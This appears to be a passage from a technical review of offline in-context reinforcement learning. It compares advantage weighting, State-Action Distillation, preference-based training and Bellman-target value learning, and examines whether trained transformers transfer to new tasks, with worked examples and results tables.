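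The inputs may have a flaw. For every earlier step, the networks receive the return from that step to the end of the trajectory, which includes rewards received after the current step. The return at the previous step equals one reward plus 0.8 times the number the network has to predict. If both networks learned to exploit this, their predictions would match, the estimated advantages would be near zero, and the weighted loss would become plain imitation. The weighted model did much better than plain imitation, so the networks probably didn't exploit this much.

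### Results against the data and against optimal labels

The paper reports its results as curves. The unweighted baseline uses the same data and kind of model, so comparing against it isolates the effect of the weighting.

| Environment | Training data | Against imitation without weights | Against training with optimal-action labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bandits | Arbitrary players | Not tested | Slightly worse |
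| Dark Room | Under 30% of optimal reward | Better | Overtook it online, similar with fixed records |
| Miniworld | Under 30% of optimal reward | Better | Better online, similar with fixed records |
| Half-Cheetah | SAC learning runs | Better | Fairly close |
| Reach (robot arm) | SAC learning runs | Better | Further behind |

On the two robot tasks, the method also outperformed Algorithm Distillation, which had SAC's complete learning histories. The researchers attribute the larger gap on Reach to the task's greater difficulty, which makes optimal labels for states outside the recorded trajectories more useful.

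The researchers generated the Dark Room and Miniworld data by mixing optimal and random actions, to make sure that the data contained the optimal ones. This made the optimal action the most common one in every state, as in Zisman and colleagues' noisy histories. The experiments therefore don't show that the weighting can correct a policy that prefers the wrong action.

Surprisingly, the model overtook one trained with optimal labels. Both models may have learned to use moves as evidence about the goal, as models trained on oracle records can. Online, this might make a model trained on optimal labels confident in a wrong goal, while one trained on weighted imitation keeps some of the data's randomness and continues to search. The researchers didn't test this explanation. In Miniworld, the comparison model had labels only for states that occurred in the data. The researchers had expected it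 to set an upper limit on their method's performance, but it performed poorly online.

The bandit results are also better than the loss alone can explain. Judging by how the researchers drew them, the mean rewards of the 20 arms had a standard deviation of about 0.3. The best arm would typically have an advantage of about 0.6 over a player that pulls all arms equally often. With $\eta=1$, that gives it a weight of 1.8, so a perfectly fitted model that sampled its actions would pull the best arm only about 9% of the time. The published pseudocode does sample, yet the model quickly found the best arm and matched or beat UCB and Thompson sampling. Perhaps the model chose more greedily than the pseudocode indicates, or the estimated advantages were much larger than the true ones. The model's lead over the two classical algorithms is also partly due to their ignoring the features that the arms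 shared across tasks.

### Labels from random behaviour

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* concludes that near-optimal actions are very unlikely to be recoverable from random trajectories alone. Chen and Paternain's *State-Action Distillation* gets its labels from random behaviour, but it runs new trials in the training tasks to find them.

To label a state in Dark Room, the method runs one trial from that state for each of the five actions. In each trial, the agent takes the action and then moves at random for a limited number of steps, the *trust horizon* $N$. The label is the action whose trial reached the goal in the fewest steps. If no trial reached the goal, the method discards the state and draws another. For bandits, a random player pulls every arm at least $N$ times, and the label is the arm with the highest average reward. The transformer then trains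 on random context and these labels, exactly as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer does with optimal labels.

If State-Action Distillation averaged results over many trials, the winning action would be the one with the highest advantage over random behaviour. The weighted policy of the Decision Importance Transformer would pick the same action if a random policy generated the data and $\eta$ were close to zero. However, State-Action Distillation tries every action, while the Decision Importance Transformer can only estimate advantages from its recorded data.

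### When a random player ranks actions correctly

Chen and Paternain assume that the first action that is best when followed by random actions is also best when followed by optimal ones. They prove this for a corridor of five squares with the goal at the left end, where the agent moves left or right and receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends on the goal. With a discount of 0.9, a random agent's expected return is 3.14 from the goal and 2.72, 1.80, 1.28 and 1.05 from successive squares to its right. Since even a random agent earns more when it starts closer to the goal, moving left is the best first action on every square.

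The assumption can fail when there are two rewards. In Chen and Paternain's counterexample, the left end of the corridor gives 1 per step, the right end gives 0.9, and the discount is 0.97. An optimal agent at the right end walks to the left end, because walking there earns about 30.4 in total discounted reward and staying earns 30. A random agent probably won't complete the walk and can't stay at the left end if it does, so the nearer reward looks better in its trials.

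The mistake loses little reward here, but it could lose much more in a task that requires several correct moves in a row. Suppose one action earns 1 immediately and ends the episode. The other leads to a reward of 10 after five more correct choices between two moves, and any error ends the episode with nothing. A random agent makes all five correct choices once in 32 attempts on average, so its average reward after the second action is only 0.31. The label would then be the first action, which earns a tenth of what an optimal agent could. Advantages over a weak behaviour policy have the same problem, because they also value an action by the rewards that follow when the weak policy makes the later choices. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Bellman targets, which value an action as if the best available choices follow it.

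### How long to trust it

For bandits with rewards between $-B$ and $B$, Chen and Paternain's Theorem 1 says that the label is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{8B^2}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1+\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and the next best. With $B=1$ and a 5% chance of error, a difference of 0.3 requires 327 pulls per arm, and a difference of 0.1 requires 2,941. In their experiments, they used 320.

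The proof compares the best arm with whichever other arm has the highest average, but treats that other arm as if it were fixed in advance. The more arms there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a high average by chance. A standard correction replaces the logarithm with $\log(K/\delta)$ for $K$ arms. With five arms, this raises 327 to about 410.

Theorem 2 extends the result to tasks with many states, provided that the random and optimal rankings agree and each action is tried enough times. The number of trials needed depends on the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, which is 0.21 in the corridor with one goal. For a 5% chance of error there, the theorem requires at least 43 steps per trial and, however long the trials are, more than 66,000 trials per action. The method itself tries each action once, for 7 steps in the smaller of the two Dark Rooms.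 So the theorem can't explain why the method works, and Chen and Paternain acknowledge that it may be conservative.

Its advice to use longer trials also doesn't hold for the simplified procedure. With a horizon of one step, only a correct action can reach the goal, so every label is right, but only states on or next to the goal get labels. With longer horizons, more of the room gets labels, but some come from trials where a bad first move was followed by lucky ones. Chen and Paternain found that the labels became less accurate as the horizon grew. In a 7×7 room, a horizon of 7 gave the best trained model. Some wrong labels do little harm, because the model learns from many examples and the correct action can still be the most common label.

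### Results, and the cost of a label

Chen and Paternain trained all the models on data from a uniformly random player. They used the early version of the Decision Importance Transformer, which weights actions by the reward that followed.

| Environment | Lead over Decision Importance Transformer, fixed records | Same, online | Difference from optimal labels, fixed records | Same, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
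| Bandit, normal rewards | 354.0% | 273.9% | −5.2% | −0.4% |
| Bandit, rewards of 0 or 1 | 289.5% | 313.9% | −18.7% | −0.2% |
| Dark Room, 7×7 | 149.3% | 41.7% | −1.3% | −3.4% |
| Dark Room, 10×10 | 266.8% | 24.7% | −14.9% | −0.1% |
| Miniworld | 122.1% | 21.7% | −52.9% | −57.3% |

The percentages have different meanings. In the first row, 354.0% means the other model lost about 4.5 times as much reward as State-Action Distillation. In the third, 149.3% means State-Action Distillation's return was about 2.5 times as high. The headline average of 236.3% combines the two measures, so it is hard to interpret.

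The comparison with optimal labels is more informative than the lead over the Decision Importance Transformer, because that method is meant for data with reasonable rewards and can't run trials of its own. Online, the model trained with labels from random trials did almost as well as one trained with optimal labels in the bandits and both Dark Rooms. In Miniworld, it earned less than half as much reward.

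Those trials take many environment steps. For the 7×7 room, Chen and Paternain report 21,445,147 steps to make data for 24,010 training environments, or about 893 each. If that count includes the 49 steps of context, finding one label took about 844 steps. They compare their total with the 2.4 billion steps needed to train a source algorithm in every environment, at 100,000 steps each. But a 7×7 room has only 49 possible goals, so the 24,010 environments must contain many duplicates. Training one agent per goal could supply all the labels and would take 4.9 million steps, less than a quarter of what the random trials used.

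The method must also be able to put the agent in any state and return it there to try the next action. A simulator allows this, but a collection of old recordings doesn't, and a physical robot rarely does. The method is also limited to a finite set of actions.

### Preferences in place of rewards

Dong and colleagues remove rewards from the model's input and training, and instead use judgments about which of two options is better. In one version, a judge compares two actions at every step, and training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the other. This model beat the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on Reach, a robot-arm task, whatever the quality of the context. In Dark Room, it needed good context to match the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. But the judgments came from a simulated judge with access to the optimal advantage of every action. If one action's advantage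 was 1 higher than the other's, the judge preferred it 73% of the time. For Reach, the researchers took the advantages from a fully trained SAC agent on each task. The model was never given optimal-action labels, but the judge used the same information that such labels require. The other version needs less information, because its judge compares the total rewards of two whole trajectories. A transformer learns to assign each step a reward consistent with these judgments, and the Decision Importance Transformer is then trained using those rewards. This version was less competitive than the first, though on Reach it clearly improved on the behaviour policy when the context was of low or medium quality.

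### Informative rewards and coverage instead of known actions

Instead of requiring knowledge of the best action, both reward-based methods depend on the rewards and on which actions the data covers. The Decision Importance Transformer needs data that already contains good actions, often enough for its weighting to emphasize them. In the navigation tasks, the researchers ensured this by adding optimal actions, which someone still had to know. State-Action Distillation tries every action itself, but a random policy must then find a reward within a few steps. This is easy in a small room but unlikely when a robot must grip an object before it earns any reward.

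Methods that make better use of the rewards still need data that covers the relevant situations. Lin and colleagues' guarantee for Bellman targets weakens as the rarest of these situations become rarer in the data, even if the recorded actions earned high rewards.

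## Learning action values instead of imitating actions

A transformer can learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring if the agent chooses the best available actions afterward, instead of learning to imitate the actions that earned the most reward. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, even if the player recorded in the data rarely took it. This is *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method, applied to a model that reads a context.

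### Reward now plus the best value next

Lin and colleagues call their version the *Q-Target Pretrained Transformer*. At each step it takes in the record so far, $D_{t-1}$, and the current state $s_t$. For every action $a$ it outputs $\hat Q(s_t,a,D_{t-1})$, an estimate of the total reward from this step to the end of the run. Outer training minimises the squared difference between the estimate for the recorded action and the *Bellman target*:

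$$y_t=r_t+\max_{a'}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a',D_t)$$

The target is the recorded reward plus the model's highest action-value estimate at the next step. At the last step, the target is the reward alone. The recorded action only determines which estimate training corrects, so the model doesn't learn to copy that action.

For example, suppose an agent starts in state A and wants to get to state B. It can move there directly for free, or go through state C, which costs 4 for each of the two moves. At B it can give up, which earns 1, or go forward, which earns 10. Either choice ends the episode. The data contain two recordings:

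- In the direct recording, the agent moves from A to B and gives up, for a return of 1.
- In the detour recording, the agent moves from A to C to B and goes forward, for a return of 2.

All estimates start at zero, and each pass through the data updates every recorded step once:

| Recorded step | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At B, give up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At B, go forward | 10 | 10 | 10 |
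| At C, move to B | −4 | 6 | 6 |
| At A, move to C | −4 | −8 | 2 |
| At A, move to B | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the second pass, the estimated value of the direct move from A rises to 10 because the best estimate at B is now 10, even though the recorded agent that made this move then gave up. An agent that follows the final estimates combines the good half of each recording by moving directly to B and then going forward, for a return of 10.

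A model that imitated one of the recordings would earn 1 or 2, and a model trained to imitate both would average 1.5. Filtering the recordings by return would keep the detour. A method that valued each action by the return that followed it would also choose the detour at A, because 2 is more than 1.

Estimating these values is harder for the transformer than it looks from the table, because its estimates depend on the context. An agent that reaches B by the direct route has a different context from one that took the detour. The data contain no example of going forward after the direct route, so the transformer must apply the value of 10 from the other recording, which is correct only if both recordings come from the same task.

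Lin and colleagues tested whether the context needs to come from a single task. Their model had to choose one of eleven actions, and the reward depended on the distance to a hidden goal. With a record of two transitions, the model chose the best action 88% of the time. Adding 24 transitions from the same task raised this to 96%, while adding 24 from unrelated tasks lowered it slightly, to 87%. With only unrelated transitions, it chose the best action 12% of the time, the same as with no record. The problem had only one step, so the experiment didn't test Bellman targets. But it supports the researchers' rule that each context should come from a single task, even when a training batch mixes tasks.

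### Why an agent that maximises value still explores

A value estimate can account for the benefit of exploring, unlike the predictions of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. This is because the record $D_t$ in the Bellman target contains the newest reward, and a more informative record allows better choices later.

In the earlier bandit example, the left arm always pays with probability 0.5, while the right arm pays with probability 0.8 in 40% of tasks and 0.1 in the rest. With two pulls left, pulling right first earns 0.95 on average and pulling left first earns 1, so the agent should stay with the left arm. With three pulls left, pulling right first earns 1.53 and pulling left first earns 1.5, so it should try the right arm. A model with accurate values would explore when there is enough time to benefit and stop exploring near the end.

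Lin and colleagues compared their model with RL² on bandits with five arms and ten pulls, using a scale where a random player scores 0% and the best possible strategy scores 100%. Their model learned from fixed records of random play, while RL² collected its own data. After a million training pulls, their model scored 85% and RL² scored 59%. After five million, both scored about 93%. So a model trained only on random play learned to balance exploration and exploitation almost as well as possible, at least over ten pulls.

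### When the maximum picks an error

Suppose the agent in the three-state example could also jump at B, but no recorded agent ever did. With a fixed dataset, training never corrects the estimated value of jumping, which depends on how the network happens to generalise. If that estimate is 15, the maximum selects it, and the value of moving from A to B also rises to 15. The agent then plans to jump, whatever jumping actually earns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would jump, earn less than estimated, and lower the estimate. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such errors accumulate and drive a policy towards unseen actions with wrongly high values.

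This can happen even when the errors are unbiased. If three unseen actions are each worth 5, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 5.85.

*Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, lowers the values of actions that the data don't support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts it with a milder remedy, which is to keep two value estimates and use the smaller one. For a finite set of actions, the version that Lin and colleagues tested adds this penalty to the Bellman loss:

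$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sum_a e^{\hat Q(x,a)}-\hat Q(x,a^{\text{data}})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the context and current state, $a^{\text{data}}$ is the recorded action, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is exactly the imitation loss of a model that turns its value estimates into action probabilities with a softmax, so raising $\alpha$ moves the method back towards imitation. *RankQ* (2026) also warns that the penalty has no limit, so long training can push the values of unseen actions down too far.

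*Implicit Q-learning*, or IQL, avoids the problem in another way, by computing its targets only from actions in the data.

### Over 150 datasets against Algorithm Distillation

*Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, by Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, compared these objectives with Algorithm Distillation on more than 150 datasets from Dark Room, Dark Key-to-Door and simulated robots. The grid-environment data came from Q-learning runs of 200 episodes, and the robot data came from SAC. The researchers kept the transformer from their Algorithm Distillation baseline and replaced its action predictions with value estimates. They scored each model by its total return over the test episodes, as a share of an expert's, so the score depends on both how fast the model learns and how well it finally performs.

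On unseen tasks in the grid environments, CQL scored 28.8% higher than Algorithm Distillation on average, and IQL scored 23.7% higher. DQN, which has no protection against unseen actions, scored 16.6% higher. The value-based models received two extra inputs, the step number and a flag for the end of an episode. Averaged over nine Key-to-Door datasets, removing them lowered DQN's score from 0.57 to 0.42 and CQL's from 0.60 to 0.56. Some of the gain may therefore come from the inputs rather than the objective, especially for DQN. On the other hand, Tarasov and colleagues tried 54 settings for Algorithm Distillation and only 9 for CQL.

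To vary the quality of the data, they cut the learning histories into thirds. These are the results for the 9×9 Key-to-Door, where the highest return is 2:

| Training tasks | Part of each history | Mean return in the data | DQN score | CQL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | First third | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 250 | Middle third | 1.68 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 250 | Last third | 1.98 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
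| 1,000 | First third | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | Middle third | 1.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | Last third | 1.98 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Both methods did better with the middle third than with the last, even though the last third has nearly perfect returns. By the end of a run, the source algorithm walks straight to the key and the door, so the data contain few wrong moves to compare with the right ones. Overestimation also does the most damage in the last third, and CQL's penalty helped most there. In the first third, the recorded agent tried many different actions, most of them poor, and the penalty hurt performance by pulling the model towards those actions.

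Algorithm Distillation never scored above 0.4 on any of the grid datasets when trained on the first third of the histories, but it was competitive when trained on the last third with many training tasks. It also outperformed CQL and DQN on small Dark Room datasets, scoring 0.29 against their 0.25 and 0.09 with 20 training goals and one history per goal. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that, with so little data, accurate values are harder to learn than actions.

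Value learning doesn't require data that shows an agent improving over time. When the researchers shuffled the episodes of each history, the value-based models still beat Algorithm Distillation on average. With the simulated robots, protection against unseen actions mattered more. TD3, which lacks this protection, did worse than Algorithm Distillation, while TD3 with an added imitation term did better.

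Trained on the first third of the histories from 1,000 tasks, DQN scored 0.63, which corresponds to about twice the average return in its data. This is only the weak form of outperforming, because the source algorithm was still improving during those episodes. The hardest test was XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds with varying rules and goals, where the researchers used 1% of an existing dataset. IQL reached an average return of 0.45 in the last test episode, more than double Algorithm Distillation's 0.21. But even IQL, the best model, did worse on these unseen tasks than the training data's average return of 0.48.

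### Values and a policy in one transformer

Liu and colleagues train a transformer with three outputs: the value $Q$ of each action, the value $V$ of the state, and a policy. They adopt IQL's way of replacing the maximum. Writing $u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ for a recorded action, they train $V$ to minimise

$$\mathbb E\left[\,\lvert\omega-\mathbb 1(u<0)\rvert\,u^2\right]$$

where $\mathbb 1(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. When $\omega$ is above 0.5, the loss penalises $V$ more for being too low than for being too high. If the recorded actions in some state are worth 0 and 10 equally often, the best $V$ is $10\,\omega$. That is 5 for $\omega=0.5$, 7 for $\omega=0.7$, and close to the maximum of 10 when $\omega$ is close to 1. The next state's $V$ then takes the place of the maximum in the Bellman target, so the target never uses the value of an unseen action. The policy learns by advantage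 weighting, as in the Decision Importance Transformer.

Liu and colleagues used $\omega=0.7$ for Dark Room and the running robots, but 0.5 for the robot arm. At 0.5, $V$ is the average over the recorded actions, so the values are those of the behaviour policy. The gains on the arm therefore can't come from Bellman targets based on the best next action.

The method also trains a separate network to predict rewards and next states. This network compresses each short stretch of recent steps into 16 numbers, which the transformer takes as input instead of the raw record.

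The clearest test of learning from poor data used recordings of medium-quality policies. In Cheetah-Vel, the reward is a penalty for missing the unstated target speed, so returns closer to zero are better. In Ant-Dir and Reach, returns are positive and higher is better.

| Method | Cheetah-Vel | Ant-Dir | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | −58.48 | 600 | 744 |
| IQL version from Tarasov and colleagues | −74.88 | 500 | 727 |
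| Algorithm Distillation | −77.30 | 184 | 626 |
| Planning with a learned model | −80.34 | 417 | 720 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | −161.88 | 174 | 715 |

Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the target speeds ranged from 0.1 to 3. If the penalty is only the difference in speed, the robot missed its target speed by an average of about 0.29 per step with Liu and colleagues' method, compared with 0.39 with Algorithm Distillation and 0.81 with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

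Several of the baselines were at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues explain that Algorithm Distillation had too little data to learn how to improve, so they used a variant that sorts the trajectories by reward. They describe the Decision-Pretrained Transformer as pure imitation here, which suggests that it learned from the recorded actions without optimal-action labels. They also say that they trained only the output layers of the IQL baseline, whereas Tarasov and colleagues trained the whole transformer through the value losses.

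Nor does the whole margin come from value learning. On data of mixed quality, Liu and colleagues removed each part of their method in turn:

| Version | Cheetah-Vel | Ant-Dir | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −35.48 | 813 | 807 |
| Without value learning | −63.66 | 784 | 752 |
| Without the compressed record | −56.19 | 694 | 792 |
| Without either | −78.35 | 591 | 737 |

Value learning made the larger difference in Cheetah-Vel and Reach, but in Ant-Dir the compressed record did.

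Liu and colleagues' full method exceeded the best return in their dataset in a test where their two supervised models never did. One of those models was the full method without value learning, so the compressed record can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that value learning can produce a better policy than any in the data. But the test used the training tasks, so it doesn't show that the model can do this on a new task.

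### Splitting the error, and what coverage costs

Lin and colleagues divide the amount by which their model can fall short of the optimum into two parts. *Sample bias* is the loss that would remain if a perfectly flexible model minimised the Bellman error on the available data. It arises because the data are limited and were collected by a particular behaviour policy. *Model bias* is the further loss from using a transformer of limited size.

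With $n$ training records of $T$ steps each, the main statistical term in the bound on sample bias grows like

$$\sqrt L\;T^2\,n^{-1/4}$$

Halving this term takes 16 times as many records. The *coverage parameter* $L$ is the inverse of the probability of the least likely combination of context and action that the behaviour policy can produce. The bound also assumes that the data include everything an optimal policy would do. It doesn't require the recorded actions to earn much reward, so random data can be good for this method.

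But contexts are whole histories, and any particular history is rare. A player choosing randomly among 10 arms produces a given sequence of 10 pulls once in 10 billion attempts, so $\sqrt L$ is at least 100,000 after 10 pulls and at least $10^{100}$ after 200. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ may be large when many histories are possible. The bound identifies coverage as the important quantity, but it can't explain results from 200-pull experiments.

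In those experiments, each task was a linear bandit with 10 arms and 5 features. Lin and colleagues trained one transformer on Bellman targets and another to predict the recorded actions. They varied how many of the records came from LinUCB, with a random player supplying the rest. The table shows regret over 200 pulls, averaged over five training runs:

| Records from LinUCB | Bellman targets | Imitation |
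|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0 | 220.9 |
| 50% | 36.2 | 140.0 |
| 90% | 37.9 | 60.0 |
| 100% | 38.1 | 46.3 |

A perfect imitator of the random player would match its regret, so the random player's regret is probably close to 220.9. If so, the model trained on Bellman targets had about a seventh of the regret of the player that collected its data. It did slightly better with the random player's records than with LinUCB's, which contain few pulls of the bad arms. Lee and colleagues' model needed optimal-action labels to beat a random player.

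To test the Bellman target, Lin and colleagues replaced it in Dark Room with the total reward that followed in the recording. The average return fell from 14.5 to 9.3 with random data and from 18.3 to 13.8 with expert data. The direction of the change fits the three-state example, but the researchers caution that their error margins don't cover differences between training runs. In a separate Dark Room experiment with random data, their model's return averaged 8.3 over five runs with a standard deviation of 8.8, so a difference of 5 could be luck. The method usually outperforms imitation, but it didn't with expert data in Dark Key-to-Door, which they attribute to the scarcity of rewards.

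### Measuring the overestimation

Lin and colleagues measured how often the highest value estimate is an error, using ten-armed bandits in which the random player never pulled three of the arms. The missing arms varied from task to task, and the model could see the features of all ten. After 199 pulls of the other seven, they checked which arm the model would choose for the last pull. Because no pulls follow that one, the model's value estimates should equal the arms' mean rewards.

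Their standard model already has some protection. It replaces the maximum with an average weighted towards high estimates, and takes the values from a slightly older copy of the network. They compared it with a version that uses the plain maximum, and added the CQL penalty to each.

| Version | Final pull goes to an unseen arm worse than the best seen arm | Average reward lost by this | Regret over 200 free pulls |
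|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6% | 0.18 | 153 |
| Standard with CQL penalty | 21.4% | 0.19 | 140 |
| Plain maximum | 25.9% | 0.29 | 212 |
| Plain maximum with CQL penalty | 25.1% | 0.28 | 205 |

On average, the models did not overrate unseen arms relative to seen ones. The harm came from choosing the highest estimate, as in the example with three equally good actions. The standard model's protection reduced this harm but did not eliminate it. The CQL penalty made no statistically reliable difference in either version and had no consistent effect in Dark Room.

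Lin and colleagues offer a possible reason. Some unseen arms are the best, and a model can work this out from their features and from other tasks in which the player pulled such arms. The penalty lowers the values of these arms along with the overrated ones. Lin and colleagues also tried only one strength, $\alpha=0.03$, whereas Tarasov and colleagues tuned the penalty for each environment and used at least 0.1 in Dark Room and Key-to-Door. The penalty helped most with narrow data from nearly optimal play, but Lin and colleagues' random player pulled seven of the ten arms. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other.

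### Offline reinforcement learning with a context

None of these objectives is specific to in-context learning. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning uses the same Bellman targets on data from a single task, and researchers developed CQL and IQL for that setting. The in-context versions add the record to the input, so one network can estimate values for many tasks and adapt them to a new task without changing its weights. When Lin and colleagues removed this context in Dark Room, the return dropped from 14.5 to 0.4.

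A policy better than any in the data is therefore less surprising from a method that learns action values than from an imitator. Offline reinforcement learning aims to produce such policies, and it can do so on one task with no context. However, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that none of the value-based methods creates evidence for outcomes absent from the data. If neither recording in the three-state example had gone forward from B, no Bellman target could have reflected the reward of 10. With many training tasks, the evidence may come from another task, as it did for the unseen arms, but it still has to be somewhere in the training set.

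How much a model can improve on its data also depends on how close the source algorithm came to the maximum score. In Tarasov and colleagues' Key-to-Door experiments, the last third of the learning histories averaged 1.98 out of 2. A value-based model could beat histories that stopped early, but it could hardly improve on the final policy of a source algorithm that had finished learning.

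## Transfer to new tasks, and the cost of the outer training

A model that solves a new Dark Room in a few episodes may have acquired a general way of learning from rewards, or it may have learned only what Dark Rooms have in common, so that it just has to find out where the goal is in a new one. Both possibilities fit the usual definition of in-context reinforcement learning, including the one in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The difference matters for any claim that a model outperforms its source algorithm. Researchers can run A3C or PPO on almost any task that gives rewards, so a model that is faster only in grid rooms outperforms them on a much narrower range of tasks than they can handle.

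### Two readings and what they predict

If outer training has produced a general learning procedure, such as trying different actions and repeating those that lead to reward, it should keep working on an unfamiliar kind of task, though perhaps more slowly. If the model has instead learned to identify which task it faces from a known family, it should be very fast within that family and fail outside it. It might even do worse than random play there, because it would consistently choose actions suited to the wrong task.

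The difference between the two readings is one of degree. The formula that Ma and colleagues derived for the best imitator weights each task that outer training might have drawn by how well that task fits the context. If those tasks are varied enough, identifying the right one amounts to learning it from scratch.

Learning without assumptions about the task also takes longer. A learner that knows how moves work in a 9×9 room can visit all 81 squares in about 80 steps, ignoring the resets between episodes. One that assumes nothing about the five actions must try each of them on every square, which takes at least 405 steps. Speed therefore trades off against generality, and a large lead over a general algorithm is a sign that the model relies on what its training tasks share.

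### The sceptical post and its replies

*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* defends the second reading. The rooms differ only in the position of the goal, and the post's author thinks they count as different tasks only in a "pathologically narrow" sense. To do well in a new room, a model would only need to go back to wherever an earlier episode ended in reward. The post responds to a common impression that Laskin and colleagues trained a model on varied tasks, such as different Atari games, and that the model then learned a game it had never seen. The author would have been convinced by a model that was trained on Dark Room and learned in context to collect keys and unlock boxes.

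One commenter objected that Watermaze is a fairly big environment, which the agent has to navigate using small images. The author replied that the goal still doesn't move between episodes. Watermaze does make the rule harder to carry out, since the agent must recognise a place and steer towards it. But the model can learn those skills in outer training, so the objection doesn't show that the model's way of learning is more general.

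Another commenter found the result unsurprising because models that predict behaviour can already simulate agents, including agents that optimise something, so they should be able to roughly copy a reinforcement learning algorithm. A third asked about later work on wider tasks. The author expected in-context reinforcement learning to remain a "rounding error" compared with what models gain from ordinary training, and repeated this about two years later. Experiments on grids and bandits can help test the narrower claim about what these models have learned, but they can't settle that forecast.

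### A bandit whose good arms change sides

Laskin and colleagues tested transfer most directly on a bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls, with UCB as the source algorithm. The better arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time during outer training and even-numbered 95% of the time at test time. The Algorithm Distillation model did nearly as well as UCB on this reversed test. RL² learned well on the training distribution but not on the reversed one, and a model trained only on expert play did poorly on both.

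A model that had learned to favour odd arms would have failed, so this is evidence for the first reading. However, the generality came from UCB, which treats all arms alike and chooses its next pull only from the record, so favouring odd arms would not help a model imitate it. RL² instead trains for reward, and in the training mix an agent gets more reward if it favours odd arms.

A simplified version shows the size of this effect. Suppose one arm always pays and the other nine never do. The table gives the average number of pulls an agent needs to find the paying arm:

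| Search order | Training mix | Reversed mix |
|---|---|---|
| All arms in random order | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Odd arms first, then even | 3.25 | 7.75 |

Searching the odd arms first is the best strategy during training, but it hurts just as much when the mix is reversed as it helped before. RL² must have had another problem too, because even with the wrong search order, an ideal agent would find the arm within 10 pulls in this simplified bandit, and RL² had 100. The real bandit's rewards are noisier, but RL² probably also handled records badly when similar ones had been rare in training.

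Both models had trained on even-arm tasks, which made up about 5% of the training tasks but were 19 times as common in the test. A shift of that size would multiply the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's regret bound by 19, because the bound grows with how much more common a task is in testing than in training.

Lee and colleagues list two other mismatches between training and deployment. The records a deployed model receives may differ from those in training, especially when it collects them itself, and its own choices may take it to states that the training queries rarely covered. Their bandit model handled noise levels that were absent from its training. This is a mild kind of transfer, since the best arm is still the one with the highest mean reward at any noise level.

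Algorithm Distillation transferred well on the bandit problem but only matched its source algorithm. In Dark Key-to-Door it learned much faster than its source, but the test tasks followed the same rules as the training tasks. None of Laskin and colleagues' experiments shows a model learning faster than its source algorithm on an unfamiliar kind of task.

### How many training tasks it takes

Laskin and colleagues also trained models on different numbers of Key-to-Door tasks and tested them all on the same held-out tasks for 300 episodes. The middle column below is this report's calculation of the expected number of different key squares in the training set, assuming they drew the tasks at random.

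| Training tasks | Different key squares, out of 81 | In-context learning on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 9 | 9 | None |
| 18 | 16 | None |
| 37 | 30 | Some, with poor returns |
| 75 | 49 | Some, with poor returns |
| 151 | 69 | Some, with poor returns |
| 1,212 | 81 | Among the best |
| 2,424 | 81 | Among the best |

A network trained on 18 tasks or fewer can lower its loss by memorising the positions, but this doesn't help it when the key is somewhere else. Training on more tasks makes memorising harder and a rule such as "return to where the reward was" more useful.

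The 1,212 training tasks are only 18% of the domain, but they probably include every square about 15 times as a key square and about 15 times as a door square. The test tasks are new combinations of these familiar positions, so the good results may be a smaller step beyond the training data than they appear. A model could do well by learning 81 separate responses to finding a key and 81 to finding a door, without any rule that covers all squares. Familiar positions alone aren't enough, however, because returns were still poor with 151 training tasks, when about 72% of the test tasks would combine a familiar key square with a familiar door square.

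Holding out whole positions is a better test. Lee and colleagues kept 20 of 100 goal squares out of training, and Ma and colleagues held out about a tenth of the 81 squares. Their models found goals on squares that had never held one in training, so they can't have relied on a list of positions. Most of those squares were probably close to training goals, so a stricter test would keep one quarter of the room free of goals during training and show how far the learned rule extends. Even a perfect result would be consistent with the rule of thumb from the LessWrong post, which works wherever the goal is.

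### New kinds of task

The robot benchmark Meta-World has separate tests for new positions and new kinds of task. ML1 changes only the positions, while ML45 trains a model on 45 kinds of task and then tests it on five others.

*Vintix* (2025) describes a model trained with Algorithm Distillation on 87 tasks from several domains. Its developers concluded that it could not yet handle significantly new tasks. It played at random level on Bin-Picking, one of the held-out Meta-World tasks, and below random level on Hand-Kettle, a task for a pair of robot hands. It improved by trial and error on some others. A model that misidentifies the task would be expected to score below random, although a single case is weak evidence that this happened.

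The successor, *Vintix II*, did much better than Vintix on held-out tasks when it had demonstrations in its context. But a demonstration shows the model what to do, so this is closer to imitation than to learning from reward. In runs without demonstrations, which test learning from reward more directly, Polubarov and colleagues found that the model reached 85% of the demonstrator's performance on familiar kinds of Meta-World task with new goal positions. On the five unfamiliar kinds, it did worse than it had with demonstrations.

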